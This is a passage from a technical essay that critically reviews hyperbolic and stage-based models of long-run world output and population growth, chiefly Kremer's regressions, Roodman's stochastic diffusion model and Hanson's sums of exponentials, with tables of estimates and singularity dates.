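with GWP in billions of 1990 dollars. The line reaches zero, and output reaches infinity, in 1972. Nielsen finds that the data follow it from 1000 to 1955 and then bend away towards slower growth. The figure for 1 CE is 77% off the curve. Since he sees no bend around 1800, he denies that there was ever a takeoff from stagnation to growth, and he rejects Galor's unified growth theory on that ground.

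Nielsen is right that a hyperbola looks like stagnation followed by a takeoff even though nothing changes along the way. But his graph is a poor place to look for a change in the nineteenth century. Taking reciprocals magnifies errors when output is small, as he says himself, and it also shrinks them when output is large. His line puts output in 1913 at about $1,980 billion, whereas Roodman's series has $2,767 billion. That gap takes up less than 2% of the height of a graph that starts in 1000. Growth rates show it more clearly:

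| Period | Growth on Nielsen's line | Growth in Roodman's series |
|---|---|---|
| 1500–1820 | 0.35% a year | 0.31% a year |
| 1820–1913 | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| 1913–1950 | 2.7% | 1.8% |

Growth rose more sharply in the nineteenth century than a hyperbola with B = 1 implies, and less sharply afterwards, as one would expect from an industrial takeoff. Nielsen's regional fits are also inconsistent with an exactly hyperbolic world total, because hyperbolas with different singularities do not add up to a hyperbola. He gets singularities of 1929 for Western Europe and 2040 for Asia. For Africa he needs two hyperbolas, the later one 4.2 times as steep, with a break around 1820 that he links to colonization.

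Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, report a singularity in 2052, give or take ten years, for both population and the economy. They add waves to the hyperbola, and these get shorter as the singularity approaches. In their best fit to population, each wave lasts about 37% as long as the one before. The waves reduce the typical error by about three quarters but require three extra constants, and the United Nations series they fitted has only three points before 1500.

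The agreement between population and output is weaker than it sounds. For world output, Johansen and Sornette only drew graphs with the date set at 2040, 2050 or 2060, and judged all three satisfactory. They also fitted the hyperbola to the logarithm of output, which implies far more explosive growth than a hyperbola in output itself. The economic date close to 2052 comes from their best fit to the Dow Jones share index, which gives 2053. They kept only fits whose waves resembled those they had found before stock market crashes, so this selection partly explains why the waves in the two series are similar. The best Dow fit also projected that the index would reach 36,000 to 40,000 between 2018 and 2020, but it ended 2020 at about 30,600.

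### Mechanisms behind the newer curves

A few physicists have tried to derive the hyperbola from a process instead of only fitting it. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto, 2025) starts from the idea that new things arise as combinations of existing ones. A population of N people contains N(N−1)/2 possible pairs, or about N²/2. If growth is proportional to the number of pairs, the growth rate is proportional to N, which gives a hyperbola with B = 1.

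For output, they assume that the growth rate is proportional to population and, following earlier work, that population has risen roughly as the square root of output. The growth rate of output is then proportional to the square root of output, so B is 0.5, close to Roodman's estimate of 0.55. This agreement is not independent support, because the second assumption is itself a summary of the historical record.

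The pairs are also hard to interpret. Bellina and colleagues relate them to reproduction, but doubling the number of partners a person could meet does not double the number of children they have. Kremer's explanation, that more people produce more ideas, gives the same equation and is more believable.

*When will androids outnumber humans?* (2026) instead uses a model in which population growth per person rises with a factor e^(Ky), where y is population and K is a positive constant. When Ky is small, this factor is close to 1 + Ky, which gives the equation the same form as Yakovenko's. The solution of this approximate equation approaches von Foerster's hyperbola near the singularity. But a pure hyperbola requires Ky to be much larger than 1, where 1 + Ky is no longer a good approximation, so the derivation isn't valid there, as the preprint partly acknowledges.

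### What a fit to levels leaves out

All the fits to levels give imprecise estimates of the singularity's date. The date depends on both B and the current growth rate, so a later date can offset a smaller B. Growth of 1.5% in 1960 is consistent with B = 1 and a singularity in 2027, but also with B = 0.53 and a singularity in about 2087. Only the change in the growth rate over time can distinguish these two cases, and the early data needed to measure that change are the least accurate.

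Johansen and Sornette call the direct fit "highly degenerate", meaning that many different curves fit almost equally well. Their own results for population show how wide the range is. (The exponents for the three fixed dates are as Yakovenko reports them.)

| Singularity | How they set the date | Exponent (1/B) | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | fixed in advance | 0.88 | 1.14 |
| 2040 | fixed in advance | 1.01 | 0.99 |
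| 2050 | fixed in advance | 1.14 | 0.88 |
| 2056 | fitted, with waves (best) | 1.4 | 0.71 |
| 2079 | fitted, with waves (second best) | 1.7 | 0.59 |
| 2078 | fitted, without waves | 1.9 | 0.53 |

The margin of ten years around 2052 is the spread of dates from several fits, not a standard error, so it does not capture this uncertainty. Johansen and Sornette fitted the curve with waves to eight versions of the population series, most of which they made by removing a few points from one end. They left out the one version whose date disagreed with the rest. That version ended in 1970, so it covered only the period before the slowdown, when a hyperbola should work best.

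Roodman notes that later fits of this type, including theirs, evidently produce no standard errors. Von Foerster's group did give a margin of error, but a margin from ordinary least squares is reliable only if each point misses the curve for separate reasons. Population estimates don't meet this condition. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's people, and the world total stayed lower for generations, so several successive estimates fall below the curve because of one event. Counting them as separate pieces of evidence makes the margin too narrow. Smooth growth causes the same problem for points that fit the curve well, because a curve that passes through the population of 1900 can hardly miss that of 1910 by much.

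The predicted date also changes as new data arrive. Von Foerster and his colleagues calculated that Charlemagne, using the estimates he could have had, would have come within 300 years of their date, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30. They offered the shrinking errors as a sign that the predictions were converging. Bellina and colleagues cite the same example, but misread the errors as the time left until each ruler's predicted singularity. They conclude that a reliable date is "almost impossible" to estimate.

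### Regressing growth on population

Kremer avoids some of these problems by changing the question. He takes the population at the start of each period and asks how fast it grew until the next estimate. Each observation then begins from the population that earlier shocks actually left behind, so an old plague no longer counts as a fresh miss. His data cover 37 periods from one million BCE to 1990. The simplest regression, with growth in per cent a year and population in billions, gives

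growth = −0.002 + 0.524 × population

The coefficient of 0.524 has a standard error of 0.026. Each additional billion people is associated with about half a percentage point of extra growth, and the constant is indistinguishable from zero, as it should be if the growth rate is proportional to population. Three other population series also give positive and significant coefficients, between 0.50 and 0.82. Random errors in the data should make the relationship harder to find, because an undercount at the start of a period makes population look smaller and its later growth look faster.

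Kremer then lets the data choose the exponent:

growth = constant + K × population^B

He weights each period by its length in two of the four versions, since growth averaged over a longer period should be less noisy.

| Periods included | Weighting | B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| to 1980 | by length | 1.03 | 0.08 |
| to 1960 | by length | 1.22 | 0.11 |
| to 1980 | none | 1.43 | 0.12 |
| to 1960 | none | 0.91 | 0.10 |

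Kremer dates a period by its first year, so the longer sample runs to 1990 and the shorter one to 1970. The labels on the last two rows are probably swapped. With the constants printed beside it, an exponent of 1.43 implies growth of about 3.8% a year at the 1980 population, when actual growth was 1.8%. A regression that explains 92% of the variation, as this one reportedly does, could not miss by that much. Swapping the labels gives both pairs the same pattern, with B around 1 when the latest periods are included and higher when they are left out. Kremer advises treating the estimates with caution because a range of exponents fits almost equally well.

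The latest periods lower the exponent because population growth stopped rising after the 1960s while population kept increasing. Kremer attributes this to higher incomes. His weighted regression shows little sign of a break at 1970, but his unweighted regression shows one. A test for a break in 1800, around the Industrial Revolution, finds none in the full sample but can find one if the sample stops at 1960. Kremer thinks it plausible that research became more productive around 1800.

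The regressions decisively reject growth that is unrelated to population. They are much less able to distinguish a hyperbola from a step change, because growth before 1700 was so slow that even a large proportional error is tiny in percentage points. In Kremer's figures, for example, population averaged roughly 20 million between 10,000 BCE and 1 CE, and 270 million between 1 and 1600. At 0.524 percentage points of growth per billion people, the regression predicts growth of about 0.01% a year in the earlier period and 0.14% in the later one. Actual growth was 0.037% and 0.073%. It doubled instead of rising thirteenfold, but both errors are under a tenth of a percentage point, so they barely affect the fit.

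Kremer emphasizes that growth rose before industrialization, and that population is a statistically significant predictor in the weighted regression for every end date after 4000 BCE. Both points count against completely flat growth before 1700. But the growth rate doubled while population increased thirteenfold, which suggests a B of about 0.3, well short of 1. Nor was the rise continuous. In his series, population grew by 0.14% a year between 1000 and 200 BCE, but by only 0.05% a year over the next 1,200 years, when the population was larger.

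Kremer also reports that the calendar year by itself explains almost nothing, but that an exponential function of the year, with the right constant, can displace population from the regression. He argues against this alternative on the grounds that few economic variables grew exponentially over this period. That is a theoretical argument, and the regression alone does not show whether growth accelerated because population was larger or because of something else that built up over time.

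### Periods of unequal length

The periods in Kremer's data range from 10 years to 700,000. Roodman objects that the regression treats chance differently depending on how far apart the estimates happen to be. Nearly all the gaps are multiples of five years, so he starts with a version of the model for a single five-year step:

change in log y = s·y^B + δ + ε

Here y is population at the start of the step, s·y^B is the growth that depends on population, δ is a constant and ε is a random shock with a fixed variance. Applying this step twice gives the model for ten years. The first shock then changes the population directly and also changes the growth rate in the second step, because growth depends on population.

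Suppose that one billion people would normally grow by 0.5% a year, and that good harvests add an extra 10% to the population over the first few decades. If B is 1, the growth rate afterwards is also 10% higher, so early luck, good or bad, compounds. Over a long period, the possible outcomes therefore spread out unevenly, with a small chance of very rapid growth. Kremer's regression instead calculates growth over the whole period from the starting population and adds a single random error at the end. Two five-year errors of this kind don't combine into one ten-year error, so the model is inconsistent when the data contain periods of both lengths.

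Equal spacing would not fully solve this, because shocks also interact with growth inside each period. Weighting by length, as Kremer does, adjusts the size of the error but not its shape. He was aware of part of the problem. When he reran the simple regression on eleven periods of about 200 years each, the coefficient doubled to 1.11, as he expected, because growth speeds up considerably over such long periods. He also noted that a model with explicit randomness would add complications.

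The objection mostly undermines Kremer's standard errors and any attempt to use the regression to estimate how likely an explosion is or when it might come. It does not show that his B is too high or too low. The results also suggest a problem with the errors. In the version that gives a B of 1.03, the Durbin–Watson statistic is 0.86, whereas it is about 2 when successive errors are unrelated. Errors in neighbouring periods therefore tend to have the same sign, and the true uncertainty is probably larger than the 0.08 in the table.

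## Roodman's statistical model of world output

Roodman avoids the inconsistency in Kremer's regression by including random variation at every moment, so that one model covers gaps of any length between data points. He applies it to world output, which he considers a better indicator than population of a society's capacity to innovate. The model has only four parameters.

### A trend with continuous shocks

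Without randomness, the model is

dY/dt = s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y

where Y is world output in billions of 1990 dollars. The first term is the hyperbolic equation, in which reinvested output produces a growth rate of s·Y^B. The second term adds or removes a constant percentage each year. It is negative if losses such as worn-out tools and forgotten skills outweigh any outside source of growth. Together the two terms give a growth rate of s·Y^B + δ.

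If B is positive and δ is negative, the terms cancel at exactly one level of output, (−δ/s)^(1/B). Output that starts above this level explodes, meaning that it reaches infinity at a finite date, while output that starts below it decays towards zero.

Roodman then adds a random term:

dY = (s·Y^(1+B) + δ·Y)·dt + σ·√(Y·Y^(1+B))·dW

Here dt is an instant of time, and dW is the step that a continuous random walk (a Wiener process) takes in that instant. The steps are independent and average zero. The walk's variance grows in proportion to time, so it is typically ten times as far from its starting point after a century as after a year. An equation like this, with a predictable trend and continuous random shocks, is called a diffusion model.

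The table gives the meaning of each parameter and the value that Roodman prefers.

| Parameter | Meaning | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| s | growth from reinvestment in an economy of $1 billion | 0.0147% a year | 0.0058 |
| B | scale effect | 0.552 | 0.049 |
| δ | constant gain or loss | −0.0034% a year | 0.0127 |
| σ | typical size of one year's shock to growth in an economy of $1 billion | 0.46 percentage points | 0.09 |

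The estimated depreciation rate, δ, is indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, the estimate means that an economy with no reinvestment would take about 20,000 years to lose half its output. Roodman notes that such a low rate makes no sense for buildings or skills but could make sense if ideas are the stock that matters in the long run.

Shocks compound, so they can greatly change when growth takes off. In his essay, Roodman graphs twenty simulated histories that all start with world output of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. One explodes by 3000 BCE, while others have not exploded by 5000 CE. He imagines that in the early case someone invented the wheel a thousand years sooner, which led to a growing series of breakthroughs.

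### Turning output into a known process

The random term has an odd form because Roodman chose it to make the equation solvable. He replaces output with

X = Y^(−B)

On a plain hyperbola, this is the quantity that shrinks by the same amount every year. With shocks it obeys

dX = (b·X + c)·dt + √(2a·X)·dW

where

- a = σ²B²/2
- b = −B·δ
- c = −B·s + σ²·B·(B+1)/2

The first part of c is the steady yearly fall, the same sB as before. The second part is a small correction for the shocks, needed because X is a curved function of Y, so equal rises and falls in output don't cancel in X.

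The mathematician William Feller studied this equation in 1951, and economists later used it in finance, where it is named after John Cox, Jonathan Ingersoll and Stephen Ross. Its solution gives the exact probability distribution of X at any later date, given the value today. Converting X back to Y gives the distribution of output. Most equations with continuous shocks have no such formula, so researchers have to approximate the probabilities by simulation.

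The formula lets Roodman estimate the parameters by maximum likelihood. For each observation, he calculates how probable the recorded output was, given the observation before it. He then chooses the parameters that make the whole sequence most probable. The oldest figures get about a third of the weight of modern ones because they are less certain.

Output is infinite when X = 0, and the modeller has to specify what happens there. X can either stay at zero, which represents a permanent explosion, or bounce back. Roodman fitted both versions to each sample and kept the one that made the data more probable. In every sample, this was the version that allows explosions.

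To keep the equation solvable, Roodman has B control the size of the shocks as well as the trend. A typical shock to one year's growth is σ·Y^(B/2), or about half a percentage point in 10,000 BCE and ten percentage points in 2019. In his series, however, annual growth since 1950 has stayed between −0.7% (2009) and 7.3% (1964). He acknowledges that this restriction may make the model misjudge how random economic history has been.

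### A test on simulated histories

To check his method, Roodman generated 10,000 artificial histories from the preferred parameters (a footnote gives the number as 1,000). Each began with output of $1.6 billion and moved forward in steps of a tenth of a year until output reached $100 trillion or 25,000 years had passed. From each history he took 36 observations, spaced as in the real data but stretched or compressed to fit the history's length. He then estimated B in each history with his method and with Kremer-style least squares.

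The true B was 0.552 every time. Estimates from the diffusion model were right on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The least-squares estimates were 0.019 too high on average, with a standard deviation of 0.136. With data this sparse, a least-squares estimate could easily come out at 0.4 or 0.7 when the true value is 0.55.

Roodman says the result follows from theory, because maximum likelihood is the most precise method when the model is correct. The simulation measures how much precision a researcher gains from it if history followed this equation, but can't show whether history did.

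### Four samples

Roodman fitted the model to four versions of his output series. Two begin in 1 million BCE and two in 10,000 BCE. In each pair, one version uses every year after 1950 and the other uses one observation per decade, plus 2019. The explosion years in the table are medians, calculated from output in 2019, with standard errors in brackets.

| Start of data | After 1950 | Observations | B | Median explosion year | Chance of never exploding, from the first date |
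|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million BCE | every year | 100 | 0.518 (0.028) | 2060 (9) | 98% |
| 1 million BCE | every decade | 38 | 0.630 (0.041) | 2041 (7) | 61% |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 97 | 0.429 (0.042) | 2073 (14) | 15% |
| 10,000 BCE | every decade | 35 | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8) | almost zero |

B is clearly positive in all four versions. Roodman mildly prefers the last, for two reasons. Language evolved 40,000 to 50,000 years ago and let people share ideas far more quickly, and he doubts that the same parameters could hold before and after that change. The three estimates from before 10,000 BCE are also especially conjectural.

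The model's fits to the long samples also imply that takeoff was unlikely. In the first row, an economy that starts from the 1-million-BCE level has only a 2% chance of ever taking off, and it did so in just one of 99 simulations. Roodman suggests that our ancestors may have been very lucky, and that only the descendants of lucky ancestors are around to study the question. His other explanation is that the model is substantially incomplete, "which surely it is".

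His second reason for using one observation per decade after 1950 is that more frequent observations would pick up booms and slumps. If output rises above its trend and then falls back, high output is followed by a few years of slow growth, which makes the scale effect look weaker than it is. Observations before 1950 are too far apart to pick up such cycles, so spacing out the later ones treats the two eras more alike.

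The spacing of observations affects the result more than the prehistoric figures do. With data starting in 10,000 BCE, moving from annual to decennial observations raises B from 0.43 to 0.55 and makes the projected explosion 26 years earlier. If the model were correct, the spacing should make little difference. Roodman's explanation is plausible for fluctuations lasting a few years, but growth has also slowed over several decades while output kept rising, whereas a positive B implies that growth speeds up as output rises. The period after 1950 supplies 69 of the 97 steps between observations in the annual sample and only 7 of 35 in the decennial one, so using decennial data also gives less weight to the period that fits a hyperbola worst.

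### The preferred equation by hand

The preferred estimates imply a growth rate of 0.16% a year in 1 CE. Output that year was $78.4 billion, and 78.4 raised to the power 0.552 is 11.1. Multiplying by s, which is 0.0147%, gives 0.163%, and subtracting the 0.003% lost to depreciation leaves 0.16%. The table repeats this calculation for other dates and compares the results with average growth over the period that followed each one.

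| Year | Output (billions) | Growth rate from the equation | Actual growth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | $1.6 | 0.016% a year | 0.005% (to 5000 BCE) |
| 1 CE | $78.4 | 0.16% | 0.04% (to 1000) |
| 1500 | $274 | 0.32% | 0.31% (to 1820) |
| 1820 | $741 | 0.56% | 0.84% (to 1870) |
| 1870 | $1,128 | 0.71% | 2.1% (to 1913) |
| 1950 | $5,318 | 1.7% | 4.6% (to 1960) |
| 1980 | $20,026 | 3.5% | 3.0% (to 1990) |
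| 2010 | $53,704 | 6.0% | 3.5% (to 2019) |
| 2019 | $73,640 | 7.1% | – |

The equation captures the broad rise in growth rates across twelve millennia, but it often misses by a factor of two or more. It is much too fast for the first millennium CE, too slow from 1820 until the 1970s, and too fast again since then. For 2019 it implies 7.1%, which is nearly as fast as the best single year since 1950. The economy actually grew by 2.9%. (The 7.1% is an average over good and bad luck. Growth along a typical path is about 6.6%, close to the 6.5% that the straight line on Roodman's third graph implies.)

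The explosion date is also easy to reproduce. In 2019, X was 1/486, or 0.00206. With the preferred parameters, c is about −0.000072, so X falls by about 0.000072 a year, and depreciation is too weak to matter when X is this small. Dividing 0.00206 by 0.000072 gives a little over 28 years, which puts the explosion in 2047.

The calculation assumes that growth jumps immediately to about 7%, because the trend growth rate in this model depends only on the level of output, not on recent growth. Starting from the actual rate of 2.9% would give 63 years, as in the earlier example, and an end date in the early 2080s.

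### A probability of 10⁻⁶⁹

The preferred fit gives a probability of about 8 × 10⁻⁷⁰ that output, starting from its 2019 level, never explodes. Nobody could be that sure of anything about the world economy. The probability is so small because the equation keeps growth positive on average unless output falls below about $69 million, enough to support some 170,000 people at subsistence. Output avoids an explosion only if random shocks shrink the economy about a millionfold from its 2019 level, against a trend of 7% growth a year.

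The equation has no term for resource limits or for income no longer leading to larger populations, so it gives no probability to growth leveling off for those reasons. Roodman explains in a footnote to the essay that his simulated ranges include the randomness of history and the imprecision of the parameters, but not uncertainty about the model's structure. Someone who thinks the structure has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong for this century, and that growth would level off if it were, should put the chance of no explosion at about one in a thousand.

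The estimate is also unstable. Its standard error is almost fifty times as large as the estimate. Across the four samples, the probability ranges from about 10⁻⁴³ to 10⁻¹⁵³, although the data after 10,000 BCE differ only in how often Roodman samples the years since 1950.

The explosion date of 2047 has a 95% margin of 16 years either way, which reflects only uncertainty about the parameters. With the parameters fixed at their best estimates, chance spreads the middle 90% of explosion dates from about 2039 to 2058. Very fast growth would arrive a few years before the explosion. Davidson reports in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth* that the model gives a 50% chance of annual growth of 30% or more by 2043.

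### Changing the historical figures

Because the ancient figures are so uncertain, Roodman tested how much they affect his results. He lowered every observation according to its margin of error, dividing output in 10,000 BCE by about 2.7 and leaving recent figures almost unchanged. B fell to 0.492 and the median explosion year moved to 2050. Raising the figures by the same factors gave a B of 0.616 and a median explosion year of 2043.

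The changes are small, but the check covers only one kind of error. It moves all the old figures in the same direction, so it hardly alters the early growth rates. Average growth from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE changes by about 6%, and from 1 CE to 1700 by about 31%. To test whether growth was already rising before 1500, Roodman would have to raise some of the early figures and lower others.

Roodman also fitted his model to a series by the economist Brad De Long, who estimated ancient incomes by a different method. De Long's figures end in 2000, so Roodman cut his own series at the same date to compare them. His series gave a B of 0.595 and a median explosion year of 2031, while De Long's gave 0.517 and 2022.

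Extending Roodman's preferred series from 2000 to 2019 also moves the predicted explosion 16 years later, from 2031 to 2047. The explosion was 31 years away in the first forecast and still 28 years away in the second.

### Population and income per person

Roodman fitted the same model to three other series, again from 10,000 BCE and with one observation per decade after 1950.

| Series | B | Median explosion year, from 2019 | Median explosion year, from 10,000 BCE |
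|---|---|---|---|
| World output | 0.552 (0.049) | 2047 (8) | 1527 |
| World population | 0.558 (0.068) | 2175 (48) | 1831 |
| World output per person | 1.699 (0.335) | 2028 (5) | 6822 BCE |
| French output per person | 0.945 (0.262) | 2065 (43) | 6674 BCE |

Roodman considers the model less suitable for population and income per person. It assumes that a quantity supplies the investment for its own growth, which makes sense for output because people can put part of it into tools, research and children. A model of population alone leaves out the economy. Income per person is output divided by population, both of which respond to output, and people don't invest the ratio itself.

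For population, B is about half the 1.03 that Kremer found in his weighted regression to 1980. The explosion date is late because birth rates have fallen. The equation is fitted to both the fast growth of the 1960s and the much slower growth since, and it fits neither period well. For 1970 it implies population growth of 0.8% a year, when the actual rate was about 2%. For 2019 it implies 1.2%, close to the actual 1.1%, but it also implies that growth will speed up again after that.

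Roodman uses French income as a proxy for growth at the productive frontier because France was near it in both Roman and modern times and has unusually long records. Both income series were nearly flat for thousands of years and then rose within a few centuries. The model needs a high B to reproduce such a sudden rise, but a high B makes the typical simulated history explode before 6600 BCE. A single equation for income per person therefore can't account for both the long stagnation and the recent rise.

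### What B implies about research

The estimate of B also bears on φ, the exponent for how existing technology affects further progress, which is zero if the same research investment always adds the same amount. As an economy in Roodman's theory with several inputs approaches an explosion, its inputs increasingly behave like single quantities that share one scale effect, which leads to an approximate link with the estimated B:

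φ ≈ 2B − 1/(2B)

A B of 0.552 implies a φ of 0.20, with a standard error of 0.18. The four samples give values of φ between −0.31 and 0.47. Roodman concludes that returns to research have been roughly constant over the very long term, even if ideas have become harder to find in recent decades.

This is a weak finding about research, because Roodman infers φ from the growth record and has no measure of research effort for most of history. The formula also assumes that ordinary inputs include nothing fixed, such as land, and that better technology doesn't, on average, change how effectively people invest in the other inputs. If land accounts for a third of output, the same algebra gives a φ of about 0.4.

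The formula also gives B for a given φ. If φ had always been −3.0, Roodman's estimate from modern American data, B would be about 0.15. Growth would still be hyperbolic, but an economy growing at 2.9% a year would take about 230 years to reach infinity instead of 63. The forecast therefore depends heavily on whether modern research or the long-run growth record is the better guide to φ.

### Where the model fits badly

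Actual output stays mostly between the 40th and 60th percentiles of 10,000 histories simulated from 10,000 BCE. The close fit is not surprising, because Roodman chose the parameters to match this one history. His goodness-of-fit tests are stricter because they check one step at a time. For each observation, he finds its percentile in the distribution that the model predicts from the previous observation. If the model is right, the percentiles should spread evenly between 0 and 100, and no percentile should help predict the next.

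The two samples with annual data fail the test for an even spread. The two with decennial data pass, though Roodman suspects they may pass only because they have too few observations to reveal a problem. All four fail the test for independence. In the preferred sample, correlation as strong as the one he found would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

The errors come in long runs. The percentiles rise from 1820 to 1870 and 1913, and fall at each observation from 1960 onwards. Similarly, output grew more slowly than the preferred equation implies in all eight intervals between 1 and 1000 CE, and then faster than it implies in the following century.

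Fitting the model to all the data at once could hide some of these surprises, because the parameters already reflect them. Roodman therefore also compared output at each date from 1600 onwards with the predictions of a model fitted only to earlier observations. With data up to 1700, output in 1820 falls at the 95th percentile of the predicted distribution. Output in 1870 and 1913 is also above the 90th percentile, even though each new fit includes the previous surprise. The four observations from 1990 to 2019 all fall at low percentiles.

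In the essay, Roodman takes the three high readings as strong evidence that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past. This concedes a lot to people who see the Industrial Revolution as a distinct event.

Some of the model's problems come from its use of a single variable, total output. It can't include the Malthusian link between population and income, and Roodman thinks this omission makes his simulated economies unrealistically unstable. Because successive errors tend to have the same sign, the true uncertainty about B is probably larger than the standard error of 0.049.

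### Constant growth as the only formal alternative

In the abstract of a draft, Roodman (2020) asked whether growth is best seen as exponential with occasional step changes or as superexponential. His formal test is narrower. He sets s to zero, which removes the scale effect from the trend and leaves a constant average growth rate with random shocks, and measures how much less probable the data become.

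The test statistic is 61.7 in the preferred sample and at least 39.5 in the others, well above the 3.84 needed to reject constant growth at the 5% level. The correlated errors may inflate these numbers, but the rejection is not in doubt. Roodman doesn't fit a stage model, with two or three growth rates, so the test can't show whether a hyperbola fits better than one.

In a comment on *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Roodman argued that whether B equals 1 has no bearing on whether a model with episodic changes in growth would do better. Elsewhere in the discussion, he gave a theoretical reason to doubt one stage model, the sum of exponentials that Hanson uses. Taken literally, the model implies that the seeds of every economic revolution, including future ones, were already present at the start of the data.

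That objection may make Hanson's version less believable, but it is not evidence about how well it fits the data, and it doesn't apply to a model in which some event changes the growth rate. A few shifts between growth regimes would produce the runs of errors in Roodman's own model, but so could shocks with lasting effects or slow adjustment between population and income. To choose between these explanations, a researcher would have to fit the rival models to the same data and penalize each for its extra parameters.

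## Models with separate stages of growth

The long runs of errors in Roodman's model could mean that growth moved between a few steady rates instead of rising continuously. Hanson fitted the best-known model of this kind in 2000. In 2020, Garfinkel argued for a looser version with one transition since farming began. A few economists now claim that productivity rises by constant amounts, not constant percentages, between occasional jumps. These models match the broad record at least as well as a hyperbola does. However, their supporters chose the number of stages, and often the dates, after seeing the data, so the good fit is weaker evidence for them.

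### Hanson's data

Hanson models world output instead of population, using a series of 54 points between 2 million BCE and 2000 CE. He measures output by the number of people it could support at subsistence. Roodman credits him as the first to model world output over such a long span.

Most of Hanson's figures come from De Long (1998), who combined population estimates with incomes he inferred from population growth rates. De Long also quadrupled the rise in output per person since 1800 to account for kinds of goods that nobody could buy then. He admits that this adjustment is somewhat arbitrary and gives a second series without it. Hanson used De Long's preferred series, which includes the adjustment, so output in his data rises 37-fold in the twentieth century. In Roodman's series, output rises about 19-fold between 1913 and 2010. Hanson's industrial stage is therefore faster than it would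 be with conventional figures.

De Long had relied on speculative, forty-year-old population estimates for the period before 10,000 BCE. Hanson replaced them with two newer ones, of about 10,000 people around 2 million BCE and half a million around 750,000 BCE. Population doubled roughly every 220,000 years between those dates, and every 250,000 years from then until 10,000 BCE, when it was about 4 million. The two rates are similar, but three points are too few to tell how much growth varied in between.

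### A sum of four exponentials

Each exponential in Hanson's first model has a starting size and a growth rate, so the four together have eight parameters. He chooses the values that minimize the squared errors in the logarithm of output. The table gives the results from his May 2000 revision. (The final version, from December 2000, describes the same two models.) The last column compares output at the end of each stage with what the earlier stages alone would have produced.

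| Stage | Doubling time | Growth rate | Largest part of output from | Increase in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 0.0003% a year | 2 million BCE | 420-fold |
| Farming | 860 years | 0.08% | 4700 BCE | 180-fold |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1.2% | 1730 | 9-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.6% | 1903 | 80-fold by 2000 |

Hanson can't identify the unnamed stage with any particular kind of economy, and he suspects that it only slows down the change from farming to industry. Without it, the fit is visibly much worse, because growth in the industrial era rose too gradually for a plain sum of hunting, farming and industry to match.

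### Sharp and gradual transitions

Hanson's second model drops the unnamed stage and lets each transition be fast or slow. It combines an old economy x and a new economy y with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the ordinary sum. Output still grows at a weighted average of the two growth rates, but the weights are now x^a and y^a. A high value of a exaggerates the difference in size between the two economies, so the larger one dominates and the switch is quick. A value near zero makes the weights nearly equal even when the sizes are very different. The new economy then affects growth long before it is large, and the old one holds growth back long after the new one has become large.

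Three stages need six parameters, and the two transitions need one value of a each. The total is again eight.

| Stage | Doubling time | Growth rate | Overtakes the earlier stages | Increase in output | Value of a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 0.0003% a year | – | 480-fold | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 0.08% | 4856 BCE | 190-fold | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 11% | 2020 | 590-fold by 2000 | 0.094 |

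The farming economy grew about 250 times faster than the hunting economy, and the industrial economy about 140 times faster than farming. Hanson also compares the hunting economy's growth with the evolutionary growth of animal brains. Over the last 550 million years, the largest brains doubled in size about every 34 million years, about 150 times more slowly than the hunting economy. He uses this only as a reference point, since brain size does not measure output.

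In each transition, the new economy's weight rises from 10% to 90% in about 4.4 / (a × the difference between the new and old growth rates) years. The values of a imply 2,400 years for farming and 430 for industry. With an ordinary sum (a = 1), farming would take 5,800 years and industry only 40. Hanson calls the farming transition sharp because its value of a is above 1, and the industrial transition gradual because its value is below 1. Measured in doubling times of the new economy, the farming transition lasts less than three and the industrial transition nearly seventy.

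Hanson argues that farming replaced hunting, while industry and farming helped each other. Hunters and farmers competed for the same land and labour, so a society gained little from having both. Better farming freed workers for industry, and industrial technology improved farming. But he warns against taking the names of the stages literally. If the industrial stage overtakes the farming stage only in 2020, much of the non-farm work done in 2000 must still belong to the farming stage. He tentatively suggests that the new stage may be organized science. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output was doubling about once a century.

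The transition in the world total could also have been gradual simply because countries industrialized at different times. Even if each one had switched quickly, their sum would have accelerated slowly. The low value of a describes only the shape of the transition, so we can't use it to tell which explanation is right.

Over recent centuries, Hanson's CES model resembles continuous acceleration. It implies growth of about 0.13% a year in 1500, 1.1% in 1800, 2.5% in 1900 and 5% in 2000. Unlike in a hyperbola, the growth rate eventually levels off, but only as it approaches 11%. The model therefore also does not predict the slowdown of recent decades, as Paul Christiano noted in the discussion of *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*.

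### How well the stages fit

Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum of four exponentials and 1.7% for the CES model. The best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004, has an average error of 10%.

These percentages probably refer to the logarithm of output. If so, when output could support 100 million people, an error of 1.8% means the model's output is off by about 40%, and an error of 10% means it is off by a factor of about six. They can hardly be percentages of output itself. In Kremer's population figures, which De Long used back to 10,000 BCE, population tripled between 1000 and 200 BCE. Output in Hanson's farming stage less than doubles in that time, so it must be off by a fifth or more on at least one of the two dates.

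The stages still fit much better than a smooth hyperbola that has to pass close to every point for two million years. Roodman's preferred version of the hyperbola starts in 10,000 BCE and allows output to fall behind after a shock and stay behind. Hanson's result counts against the smooth curve but does not test Roodman's version.

Hanson also checked his models by refitting them to data up to 1900. The sum of four exponentials then predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold rise in his data. The CES model, which he prefers, predicted only 22-fold growth because it put industry's takeover at about 2060 instead of 2020. Predicting a century left out of the fit is a harder test than fitting the whole series. But if De Long spread his fourfold adjustment evenly over two centuries, it accounts for a factor of two in each, and a model can easily extrapolate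 such a steady adjustment.

### Growth before 1500

Both stage models and a hyperbola can explain why growth in Roodman's series was about twice as fast from 1 to 1500 CE as from 10,000 BCE to 1 CE. In Hanson's model, farming overtakes hunting only about halfway through the earlier period.

Dividing the earlier period at 5000 BCE separates these explanations better:

| Period | Average growth in Roodman's series |
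|---|---|
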